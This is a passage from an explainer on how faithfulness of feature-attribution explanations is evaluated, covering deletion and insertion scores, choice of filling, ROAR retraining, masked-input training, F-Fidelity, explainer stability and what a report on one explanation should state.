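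An explainer can also optimise the score directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion curve. As expected, it beat competing methods on these scores on average. Optimising the score is reasonable if it measures the right thing, but the network's good results on the score are not evidence that it does. Møller and colleagues also report results on other measures for this or a similar reason.

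Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the filling used to replace the deleted pixels. They also prove that the ranking can depend on the filling for linear models. For example, with $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, so Gradient × Input gives the best ranking. Adding noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the gradient gives the best ranking.

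The ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but this was because about 80 percent of the score came from images far from the training data, as measured in the network's internal features. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to that data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards attributions that quickly bring the image closer to the training data. This gives further reason to doubt that Local Attribution's high insertion scores support staying near the input.

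The filling can matter less in a narrower comparison. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the same two methods had the best deletion scores with every filling, but the filling affected which of the two came first.

Picard and colleagues propose making a filling for each network, an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer close to zero. It removes more information than the usual fillings and is closer to the training data. But finding it requires access to the network's internals, and the search may not reach the best image. A filling that contains no information for one network may also contain some for another.

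*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes an earlier repair that keeps the usual filling but gives unfamiliar images less weight. It multiplies the predicted probability at each deletion step by a score for how familiar the image is. The formula as written has a serious flaw, because low deletion scores are good and an unfamiliar image lowers the score even if the prediction hasn't changed. If the probability is 0.9 and the familiarity is 0.1 throughout, the result is an excellent 0.09. Dividing by the total familiarity would prevent this.

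### Retraining the model

Another solution is to train new networks on blanked-out images, so that the test images resemble the training images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The method replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the attributions had found the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate.

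A comparison with random pixels shows why retraining matters. Removing a random 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet images cut a network's accuracy from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from a lack of information. With retraining, ranking pixels by the gradient or by integrated gradients did no better than ranking them at random.

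ROAR has several weaknesses of its own:

- **A different model.** The retrained network may rely on pixels that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a large fall in accuracy still suggests that the original used the removed pixels.
- **Redundancy.** If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.
- **No verdict on one explanation.** ROAR evaluates a method's attributions for a whole data set, so it can't tell a refused applicant whether one explanation is right. It is also expensive, because each method and each share of removed pixels requires new networks.
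- **Clues in the mask.** The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, and the retrained network can learn to use it.

The shape of the removed region also affects ROAR scores. Song, Cha and Seo (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023) removed half the pixels from each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing them without reference to any model. Retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 percent when they formed one rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as far more informative about the model, though neither choice of pixels contains any information about it.

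Song and colleagues also blurred the attributions of real methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant that fills in the removed pixels instead of retraining, in 78 of 81. They argue correctly that blurring can't add information about the model, so a better score need not mean a more informative attribution. But blurring can make an attribution more accurate by averaging out noise, so the experiment with rectangles is clearer evidence of bias.

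### Training on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar queries for a different reason. They accept that when replacing a word lowers a trained model's confidence, the replacement caused the drop. But if the model wasn't trained on such inputs, its response depends largely on chance, such as its random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

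Their remedy is to train the model on both ordinary texts and copies with most words masked at random. This made text classifiers up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on masked texts and 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it also lowered the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search from 56 to 32 points, which means that much of the original score had come from the model's response to unfamiliar texts.

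However, the developer has to train the model this way from the start. An auditor who retrains a bank's model is no longer testing the one the bank used to refuse the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise defines an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the masked inputs used to compute it. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that their training method completely removes the influence of chance.

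Hase and colleagues found that accuracy was often more than 10 points lower when they averaged over realistic replacement words proposed by a language model than when they used a plain mask. They interpret low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input. But fluent replacements can also lower accuracy by adding evidence for another answer, as in the soup example.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune only a copy of the model, using inputs with random parts missing. They then remove a random part of the features that the explanation highlights, never more than was missing from the training inputs. The same copy can be used to test every explainer, and because its training masks don't depend on any explanation, they can't leak the class as ROAR's can.

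To test the score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution, so they knew the correct order, from least to most noisy. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM attributions on two image collections. A correlation of −1 means the score recovered the order perfectly, and a positive value means it tended to rate noisier attributions as better.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
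|---|---|---|
| Remove all highlighted features | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Remove a random part of them | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

With another attribution method, removing a random part was enough to give a perfect order on both collections, even without fine-tuning, so much of the improvement seems to come from staying closer to the original input. On short film reviews, removing all the highlighted words already gave the right order. Fine-tuning made a clear difference in the hardest image test, but as with other retraining, the fine-tuned copy may not behave like the original model.

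A newer approach keeps the model unchanged and generates a new input without the highlighted content. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does this for video. It also deletes an equal number of items at random, to check whether deletion alone explains the change in the model's output. As with inpainting, the generator may restore the content it should remove.

### Running the explainer again

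An explanation that changes when only the random sample changes is unreliable, even if its fidelity is high. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures this variation by rerunning LIME and KernelSHAP on unchanged inputs to a random forest trained on census data. Patel then grouped people's ages into a few bins before passing them to the forest, and compared the resulting change in age's attribution with the variation between runs.

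KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than its ordinary variation in all six main tests, but LIME's did so in only two. LIME's attributions were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. That comparison isn't quite fair, because KernelSHAP ran the model on about 60,000 records for each explanation and LIME on 5,000, and using more records would make LIME more consistent.

Patel also found that LIME's surrogates fitted about equally well in all conditions, even when their coefficients changed, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the change. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since an explainer that always returns the same attribution is perfectly stable even if that attribution is wrong.

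### What to state about one explanation

A report on one explanation should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. This example uses invented figures for a refused loan applicant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Region of interest | Borrowers similar to the applicant, defined as the 200 nearest records |
| Sampler | Complete records drawn from 150 of the 200, with no values changed |
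| Fidelity near the input | A typical error of 3 percentage points on the other 50 records, compared with 9 for a constant prediction |
| Fidelity further away | A typical error of 20 percentage points on all borrowers |
| Unrealistic samples | None broke a listed constraint; 5 percent were anomalous, compared with 10 percent of new real records |
| Stability | The same leading reason in 19 of 20 runs with new samples |

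The comparison with a constant matters because a small error is easy to achieve where the model's output hardly varies. Testing on real records, as mirrored neighbourhood fidelity does, keeps the test realistic, but a small region may contain too few of them. The tester then has to generate inputs and report how realistic they are. A shortage of real records also limits an auditor without access to the model.

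Burger recommends keeping these results separate, because a combined score would depend on how much each one matters for the application. For an attribution without a surrogate, the report should give the results of a removal test instead of fidelity figures. It should also state how much of the input was removed, what replaced it, and whether the test used the model that made the decision.
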